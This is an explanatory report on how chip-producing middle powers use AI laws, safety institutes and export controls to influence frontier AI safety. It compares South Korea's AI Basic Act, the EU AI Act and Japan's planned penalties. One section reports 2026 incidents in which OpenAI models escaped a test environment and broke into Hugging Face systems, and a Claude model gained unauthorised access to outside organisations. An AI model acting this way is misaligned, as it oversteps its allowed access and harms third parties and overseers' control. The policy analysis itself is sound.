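# How chip-producing middle powers approach frontier AI safety

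## Who makes the chips and who makes the frontier models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few American companies train the strongest of them, and Chinese companies are some months behind. More countries are involved in making the chips that run these models. American firms design most of the chips, but a Dutch firm builds the machines that print them, Japanese firms supply materials and equipment, a Taiwanese firm does most of the manufacturing, and two South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea thus play a large part in producing the chips but very little in training the models. Their governments have passed or adopted AI laws, set up bodies to test models and restricted exports of chips and tools. It is unclear whether their place in the supply chain also gives them influence over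 how safely others build the models.

All four are middle powers, which here means advanced economies other than the United States and China that have some influence in AI or chips. The term fits Taiwan loosely, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) uses a different grouping, "technological swing states", for middle powers with technical capacity and enough strategic flexibility to deal with both Washington and Beijing. Its cases are South Korea, Singapore and India, of which only South Korea has a commanding position in advanced chips.

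Frontier safety policy deals with two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of human control. In the first, a capable model could help unskilled people break into computer systems or prepare a biological attack. In the second, an AI system could pursue goals its developers did not intend, and people could no longer correct it or shut it down. Both dangers cross borders, so a country that trains no frontier models is still exposed. Both also depend on how a few companies, known as frontier labs, decide to test a model, when they release it and what they hold back. Safety norms are the rules and shared expectations, binding or not, about those decisions.

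### From design to data centre

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain that few firms can perform and that is hard to replace. A high market share does not by itself create a chokepoint, because rivals may be able to take over the work if they have the skill and spare capacity.

The supply chain begins with chip design, mostly at Nvidia in California. Nvidia chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks who owns such chips. Buyers have some choice, since Google, AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei also design AI chips. Nvidia and AMD do not manufacture their own chips.

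Factories that make advanced chips need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Making advanced chips most efficiently requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light; deep ultraviolet (DUV) light is enough for less demanding layers and older kinds of chip. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, the world's only provider of EUV systems is ASML, a company based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands.

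The physics partly explains why nobody has copied the machine. ASML describes a process in which laser pulses hit tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial sources. Each droplet explodes into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off a burst of EUV light. Almost all materials absorb that light, so the machine directs it with mirrors, each made of more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

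ASML developed those mirrors with Zeiss, a German optics company. A longform.social commentary on ASML's accounts identifies Carl Zeiss SMT as the only supplier of the optics. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its 2025 annual report, lists heavy dependence on a few single-source suppliers as a risk. The heise online article *Lithography systems* says ASML can raise output only gradually, partly because it relies on Zeiss and on Trumpf, a German laser maker. ASML sold only 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 418 the year before. Shilov (2026) writes in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that demand for ASML's machines will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are already eager to place orders for 2030.

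ASML's hold on DUV is weaker. Its main competitors there are the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon, and Chinese firms are developing their own machines. The analysts cited in *China’s DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) think the Chinese effort does not yet endanger ASML's dominance, and they see more danger in what the American government might do.

Japan matters most for the equipment and materials used in the steps around the lithography machine. Tokyo Electron is the leading maker of the equipment that coats wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the pattern, and develops the film after exposure. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical are among the main producers of the photoresist itself. Many of these materials have rivals, but a chipmaker tunes its whole process to the one it uses and has to retest and readjust if it changes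 supplier. Because Japan's strength is spread over many firms and products, it is less visible than ASML's monopoly and harder to measure with a single market share.

Most AI chip designs go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The market research firm IDC forecasts a share of only 44% for TSMC in 2026 (Zeng, *Foundry 2.0*, 2026). The two percentages do not conflict, because IDC defines the industry more broadly.

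TSMC is no longer the only firm using the most advanced chipmaking techniques. Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was not due until the third, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC's capacity is harder to replace. TechInsights describes a shortage across the leading edge, and TrendForce reports that AI demand has kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked. If TSMC stopped production, its customers could find other firms able to make advanced chips, but none with enough spare capacity to fill their orders.

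An AI processor is of little use unless its memory can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, beside the processor. Three companies sell nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%.

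SK hynix had 64% a year earlier, and it may already have lost first place. The investment bank Bernstein estimates third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) points out a limitation, which is that Bernstein derived these estimates from the export statistics of the regions where the two firms produce. They are therefore rougher than company accounts. The order hardly matters for South Korea as a country. The bank UBS forecasts that in 2027 Samsung will ship 41% of HBM by storage capacity and SK hynix 39%, so the two South Korean firms would together supply four fifths of the total.

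A buyer could at least partly replace one South Korean supplier with the other, but Micron's output is far too small to replace both. China's CXMT raised its share of total DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint Research expects the South Korean firms to keep their lead in the more valuable kinds of DRAM. A Counterpoint analyst told 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, that buyers now worry more about securing memory than about its price.

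The processor and its memory must then be packaged together. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a shared layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity to 125,000 wafers a month. Taiwan therefore both fabricates and packages many AI processors, so a new foundry elsewhere would not by itself remove the dependence on Taiwan.

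Most finished processors end up with American owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset does not cover every owner, but ownership would still be concentrated even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

### The makers of the strongest models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead in frontier models in late 2026. China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Open models trail proprietary ones by five to twelve months on benchmarks, according to figures Tran cites. Those figures predate the current models, so the gap may have changed.

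South Korean and Japanese developers are further behind. Chatham House writes that Japan relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing power and access to frontier models, and spends its own money on Japanese-language models for government services. It calls this approach hedging and places Singapore in the same group. The Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French model developer Mistral AI in 2025 for a share of about 11%. ASML says it invested to use AI in its products, research and operations.

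### Market position and government power

Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold, or offering to supply, something it needs. People often speak of "Dutch" or "Taiwanese" leverage without distinguishing a firm's market position from its government's power over that position. ASML decides what lithography machines to build and negotiates with its customers, while the Dutch government's main power is to refuse permission to export them. It does this through export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain places or people.

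Other governments have that power too. ASML needs licences under Dutch, American and other laws for its EUV systems, certain DUV systems and some other products. The United States also limits the help that Americans may give to advanced chip factories in China, even with equipment from other countries. ASML states that it controls neither the licensing process nor the criteria for approval. Its monopoly is therefore partly subject to American decisions, and the Dutch government could not assume sole control if it wanted to use that monopoly for its own ends.

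Restricting exports of lithography machines could also cost ASML sales. Customers in China accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025, those in Taiwan for 25.5% and those in South Korea for 25.0%. The frontier labs do not buy lithography machines, so a Dutch restriction meant to influence them would first harm chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, which are based in countries with much the same interests as the Netherlands.

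The four countries also have different legal starting points. A framework law sets out principles, bodies and powers for AI and leaves much of the detail to later rules. A safety institute is a public body that tests models for dangerous abilities and develops methods for doing so. The testing bodies below fit this definition to varying degrees.

| Country | Supply-chain position | Framework law | Testing body | Main export-control exposure |
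|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Most of the world's HBM; second-largest foundry | AI Basic Act | Korea AI Safety Institute | American limits on HBM sales to China and on tools for South Korean factories there |
| Japan | Photoresist, coating equipment, DUV machines | AI Promotion Act | Japan AI Safety Institute | Japanese licences for chipmaking tools, under American pressure to go further |
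| Taiwan | Largest foundry; advanced packaging | AI Basic Act | AI Evaluation Center | American rules on advanced chips for Chinese customers; Taiwan's own controls |
| Netherlands | Only maker of EUV machines; leader in DUV | EU AI Act | European Commission's AI Office, for frontier models | Dutch and American licences for EUV and some DUV machines |

Chatham House is fairly hopeful that countries can gain influence by specialising in one part of the supply chain, and it calls ASML's dominance a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands. It also concludes that the superpowers' dominance over investment, data, computing power and the frontier models themselves limits this influence. It recommends that a country offer frontier companies its specialised capability in return for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. Such a deal would not by itself change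 how a lab tests or releases a model.

A government can also lose a strong position when a foreign company buys a domestic one. Google bought DeepMind, a British AI company, in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House now counts the sale as a major strategic loss, though many in Britain took the price as a vote of confidence at the time. It advises middle powers to give themselves the authority to block such acquisitions.

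Tran argues that a technically capable middle power trusted by several sides can instead gain influence by running certification, audits and disclosure for frontier models, and by mediating between rival systems of rules. Oversight moves towards these procedures because even developers only partly understand their models, and because the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's abilities or commitments. If Tran is right, Singapore could matter as much as South Korea without making any HBM. The argument assumes that the auditor can get access to the models, which for now is up to the labs and their home governments.

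## Binding duties on frontier developers in South Korea and the Netherlands

A government can require labs by law to do safety work, file reports and undergo inspections as a condition of serving customers in its territory, without waiting for them to offer access to their models. South Korea does this through its AI Basic Act. The Netherlands is covered by the EU AI Act, which applies directly in every member state. Both laws bind foreign companies and use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which they treat a model as frontier AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. The threshold counts all the operations in training, regardless of how fast the computers perform them.

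### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The amended version has more than forty articles, many of them about promoting the industry (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026). Only Article 32 sets safety duties for systems with very high training compute, which South Korean officials call high-performance AI. Other articles require labels on AI-generated content or regulate "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and transport. A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and its operator then has both sets of duties.

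The Act leaves most of the detail to lower-level regulations. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's guide, describes four levels of rules: the Act, an enforcement decree, ministry notices and guidelines. Article 32 of the Act creates the safety duty, and the decree sets its compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The guidelines explain how to measure compute, for example from hardware logs.

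In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT cites foreign rules and advances in the technology as reasons for the 10^26 threshold, noting that California uses the same figure while the EU uses 10^25. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, a system that passes the threshold must meet two further conditions to come under Article 32: it must use cutting-edge technology, and its risks must be capable of significantly affecting users' safety and fundamental rights. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government guidance for exporters, lists similar criteria.

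An operator whose system meets the conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. According to *Korea's New AI Law*, published by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, the operator must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The law firm Cooley adds that operators may have to report the results to the science ministry.

These duties became binding before the ministry had finished explaining how to carry them out. The notice on Article 32 was still a draft on 24 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, when the software industry association BSA commented on it. In *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished revising the wider law. The changes to the Act due to take effect in July dealt with other matters, such as the use of AI in the public sector,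 according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

The Act extends to AI systems outside South Korea if they affect users or markets inside it. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
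- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

According to the International Trade Administration, the requirement may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order. The representative is legally responsible for answering official inquiries and handling safety reports. Because these conditions concern the size of the business, a company may need a representative even if none of its models comes near 10^26 FLOP. The requirement gives the ministry someone in the country to whom it can address an order, even when the developer and its computers are in California.

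The ministry can investigate a company, order it to correct a violation, suspend a service that threatens safety and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). According to Cooley, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a representative, disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. Cooley does not list neglect of Article 32 as a ground, so a developer that skipped its risk assessment would probably be fined only if it then disobeyed an order to comply.

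The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally postpone investigations and fines except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

It is not publicly known whether the ministry has applied Article 32 to any model. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary from a privacy professionals' association, predicts that very few models will ever qualify. The ministry said the decree put promotion ahead of regulation. It has an interest in a high threshold because the government is also funding the development of a South Korean frontier model.

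### EU rules in the Netherlands

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also consider other evidence, such as test results and the model's reach in the EU market, and can change the threshold as the technology develops.

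Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* lists as risk assessment, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers they must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not remove these further duties.

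A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Most leading Western labs signed it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

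The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask, for an evaluation, for source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous twelve months.

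In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the EU market. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Dutch supervisors have no part in this enforcement. The AI Office supervises both the models and the products that a model's own developer builds on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, so a Dutch regulator could check whether a Dutch insurer's chatbot tells customers they are talking to a machine, even if the chatbot runs on an American model. Under a separate European Commission regulation, national supervisors can ask the EU's Scientific Panel of independent experts for help.

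The Dutch government can still try to shape the EU's approach, as any member state can. Hungary, which does not make lithography machines, has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). The Commission's authority comes from the size of the EU market, about 450 million people, and ASML's monopoly adds nothing to it. South Korea likewise relies on access to its users, not on its memory chips, but it has only about 52 million people.

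### A worked example: thresholds and fines

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. For models that use only some of their parameters for any one token, the formula includes only the active ones.

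Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly twice the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the South Korean one. The table compares this hypothetical model with two others.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Above the EU line (10^25)? | Above the South Korean line (10^26)? |
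|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 8 trillion | 9.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, but two more conditions apply |

A developer training a model with 200 billion parameters would cross the EU threshold after about 8.3 trillion tokens and the South Korean threshold after about 83 trillion. The formula covers only the main training run. Later training, which teaches the model to follow instructions or solve problems, adds to the total compute and could push a borderline model over a threshold.

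Any general-purpose model above the South Korean threshold is also above the EU one. For a lab that sells the same model in both places, South Korean law therefore adds a second regulator but does not cover any model that falls outside the EU presumption.

The difference in fines is much larger. A developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover could face an EU fine of up to €300 million. The South Korean maximum for one violation would still be 30 million won, roughly what such a company takes in every minute. If the company earned 2% of its turnover in South Korea, each day its service was suspended there would cost it about €550,000 in sales, many times the maximum fine. The ministry's influence over a large lab thus depends mainly on whether it is willing to cut off South Korean users.

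### South Korea's claim to be first

The EU set formal safety requirements for frontier AI before South Korea did, although Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that South Korea was becoming the first country to do so. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, five months before the South Korean Act. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year after those duties began (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

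South Korea can still claim to be first in a narrower sense, since the EU is not a country and the South Korean ministry had enforcement powers about six months before the Commission did. But the ministry deferred most investigations and fines, while the Commission began sending formal requests within weeks of getting its powers. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) calls the South Korean law the first "fully implemented" AI regime to cut across all sectors. That claim is easier to defend because it is about the law as a whole, not frontier safety.

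### Objections to compute thresholds

Industry groups and some policy analysts object to using compute to decide who has safety duties. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the South Korean threshold blunt and argues that regulators should judge how systems perform instead of asking for reports on process. The Korean edition, *통합적 접근의 명암* (김 and 오마르, 2025), argues that such rules add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

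Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer with better data or methods can get the same abilities with less compute, and two models trained with equal compute may carry very different risks. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are well behind the frontier.

Compute has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas a regulator relying only on performance would have to wait until the model had been built and tested. Both laws also allow for the roughness of the measure, the EU by letting developers contest the presumption and South Korea by adding its two other conditions. In both systems, regulators mainly use the threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look.

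Performance tests also have a weakness. Martino Lena points out that labs still largely decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes classifying these choices publicly so that outsiders can see them. Without a measure like this, a performance-based rule could let labs set the standard by which regulators judge them.

The IAPP commentary makes the opposite criticism of the South Korean threshold, that it is too high to cover many models. Lowering it to the EU level would cover more models but would do little to change labs' behavior as long as the fine stays at $21,000.

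### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 were the first serious test of the EU's powers. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

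At the end of August, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first requests for information. It is unclear who received them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, counts more than thirty recipients, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name any recipients and that Virkkunen said it had not written to every developer.

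*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

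Formal proceedings may follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Proceedings could lead to a fine, but the Commission would first have to give each company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. It could also close the case without a penalty.

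The companies' best defence may be that the law does not apply to what happened. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The duties to test models, protect them and report incidents apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Huxiu concludes that the Act has a structural gap, because a model can do serious damage before anyone sells it. The law firm Weil, in its guide *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, also interprets the Act as generally excluding models that a company uses only internally.

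Weil acknowledges exceptions, however. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, an unreleased model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that unreleased models may come under the Act for this kind of reason. This matters more as labs use internal models to help build the next ones.

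The Commission also has an argument based on timing. It considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains, and the duties continue from then on. On this view, a company that eventually sells a model cannot ignore the risks it created while testing it. This fits Stanciuc's account of the planned case, in which the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

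Much will depend on what each model was for. OpenAI's report, which Andrš quotes, attributes the "broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident to a research model that the company used only internally. The exception for essential processes might apply if staff relied on that model to develop products, but the research exemption looks stronger if it was purely an experiment. The incident involved two OpenAI models, and the answer may differ between them.

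OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the law required this, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported. If the research exemption covers internal tests, regulators will depend on labs to volunteer some of the clearest warnings of lost control.

### Whether domestic law changes what American labs do

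South Korea and the EU can set conditions for entering their own markets, but they can't tell an American company how to train models for American customers. Those conditions may still affect other markets if a developer finds it too costly to build a separate version for each one. When EU rules become a worldwide standard in this way, people call it the Brussels effect.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that EU rules last when officials introduce them quietly and companies build their compliance systems before politicians take much notice. Europe's data protection law may have succeeded this way. Leicht thinks this approach no longer works for frontier AI, because AI is now a prominent political issue and the American government watches closely for foreign rules that bind its technology companies. If an EU requirement becomes a real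 burden, he expects the labs to call on Washington for help and the Commission to give way.

Leicht considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice a very effective way to carry out the Act, and he thinks the weaknesses of the wider law affect general-purpose models least. But he doubts that the extra transparency is worth the effort when California already has its own frontier AI law, SB 53. Huxiu's account partly supports him, since American state laws already address some risks of internal use through risk assessments and yearly outside audits, while it is unclear how far EU law covers such use.

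Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the American government had treated enforcement of the EU's digital markets rules as an attack on American commercial interests, and might treat enforcement of the AI Act the same way. The AI Office is also small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety. Developers can also stay out of the EU, and Weil advises American developers who want to avoid the Act to exclude use there in their contracts.

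The labs have complied with a good deal so far. Most of the leading Western labs signed the code. OpenAI told the AI Office about its security incident, and both OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's formal requests. Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to reach the EU a few weeks later than other markets while companies complete their compliance work. This suggests that the law affects what labs disclose and may affect when they launch models in Europe.

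It is much weaker evidence that the law changes how developers build models. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face incident publicly, so it might have told regulators even without a duty to. Signing a code changes little for a company that already does most of what the code requires, and a delay of a few weeks in Europe does not change the American release. Leicht's claim that foreign law cannot constrain development therefore remains plausible. His prediction that the Commission will back down is still untested, because the Commission has not yet demanded anything that would heavily burden a lab. An order to contain internal models more securely would do so, since a lab could hardly run separate test environments for Europe and everyone else.

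South Korea has made even less progress in binding frontier developers. Its ministry has deferred most enforcement of its AI law, which the US International Trade Administration describes to American companies as flexible and less prescriptive than the EU's. This leniency may help South Korea avoid a dispute with Washington, but it gives the labs little reason to change their models.

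## Promotion laws in Japan and Taiwan

Japan and Taiwan have AI laws too, but neither lets officials fine a frontier lab or order it to do anything. Both are framework laws written mainly to spread the use of AI, and they leave safety largely to guidance. After more than a year of this approach, Japan's government wants to add penalties for providers of the most capable models. Taiwan's law is newer, and regulators there have until January 2028 to bring their rules into line with it.

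### Japan's AI Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Act (Act No. 53 of 2025) on 28 May 2025, and it was fully in force by 1 September. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), states that the act's purpose is to promote AI research, development and use for the good of citizens and the economy. Most of the 28 articles give the government tasks, such as providing computing facilities and training specialists. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* calls the act an "innovation-first" blueprint.

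Only a few articles concern safety. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms, which it did in December 2025. Article 16 requires it to monitor AI trends at home and abroad and analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate uses of AI have infringed citizens' rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or "take other necessary measures". Article 7 requires any business that develops, provides or uses AI to cooperate with the government's measures, while universities need only try to cooperate. No article sets a penalty for refusing.

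Foreign companies that do AI business in Japan should expect the Act to apply to them as well, according to the legal guide Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

Publicity is probably the strongest pressure the government can apply. When the Diet passed the Act, Yeni Şafak's *Japan passes AI law targeting misuse risks* (2025) reported that officials could name companies linked to criminal uses of AI. The Act doesn't explicitly provide for naming companies, so officials would have to rely on their general power to provide information or take other measures.

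The government soon tried persuasion. In January 2026, users were making sexual deepfakes with Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X. Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, asked X to fix the problem immediately but had received no response by 16 January, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). The government then threatened "all possible measures", its sternest warning up to that point, according to Kwaak's *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (2026). The AI Act itself provided few such measures. Several other governments were acting against Grok at the same time, so even a prompt fix would have been weak evidence that Japanese guidance works.

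### How the first Basic Plan became the second

The Act also requires the cabinet to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. The first plan, dated 23 December 2025, aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" and to build its strategy on trustworthy AI. To lead by example, the government is introducing an AI service called GENAI for 180,000 of its employees.

Officials were already revising the plan six months later. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, their draft stressed the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The Cabinet Office published the revised plan, *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), in English in July.

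Much of the new plan is about agentic AI, meaning systems that decide on steps, carry them out, check the results and adjust until they reach a goal. The government wants agents throughout industry and public administration, partly because Japan is short of workers. It also worries that an agent could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human help, that a chain of malfunctions could cause a large failure, and that it will be unclear who is responsible when an agent does harm.

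The plan proposes "responsible agile governance". "Agile" means officials act early, check the results and adjust, rather than waiting until they can write a complete rule. "Responsible" governance combines laws and guidelines with technical controls inside AI systems and clear responsibility within the organisations that use them. If a hospital let an AI agent order medicines, for example, a ministry guideline might cover such purchases, the software might cap the agent's spending, and a named manager might be responsible for its mistakes.

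The government promises to use Article 16 more quickly and to review its rules continuously, including the AI Act. The AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister, will collect information on incidents and encourage ministries to check their rules against that information. A cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield includes warnings to operators of critical infrastructure and the use of frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government systems. The government also promises to add staff to the Japan AI Safety Institute and to revise the plan about once a year.

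These are nearly all promises about what the government will do, and they add no duties for the labs. The cybersecurity measures make Japan more dependent on the labs, since the strongest models for finding security weaknesses are foreign. The commitment to review the Act had more effect, and within four months officials were drafting binding rules.

### Japan's plan to add penalties

A Cabinet Office working group of seven experts held its first meeting on the Act on 28 October 2026. Members said Article 16 worked in some respects but not others, according to a Japanese news report on the group's papers, 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One problem is that the article refers to cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed, so it is unclear whether officials can use it to ask for a report when harm is only likely. Members also noted that Japan's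 sector laws mostly regulate how people use AI, so nothing covers the development and testing of models.

The group's outline, ready by 18 November, recorded that some businesses had refused to cooperate with government surveys under Article 16, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). This is the most direct evidence so far against relying on voluntary cooperation, but it is thin. The outline identified neither the businesses nor the surveys, and the businesses may not have included frontier labs.

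The outline would require providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend measures and issue orders. A provider would face penalties only for withholding a report or disobeying an order, not for neglecting safety itself. South Korea's law seems to work in much the same way.

The duties would cover cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and serious disruption caused by an AI system behaving unexpectedly. They would apply to any provider, Japanese or foreign, whose model is capable enough to play a central part in such harm and has a certain level of use in Japan. The group has not said how it will measure capability, though one opinion at its first meeting was that compute alone would not be enough.

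Companies disagreed about how far the rules should go. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the group that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked for one evaluation and one report to satisfy several countries. Google opposed duties that apply before a model's release and wanted to report only incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, mainly wanted protection for trade secrets and equal treatment of foreign competitors.

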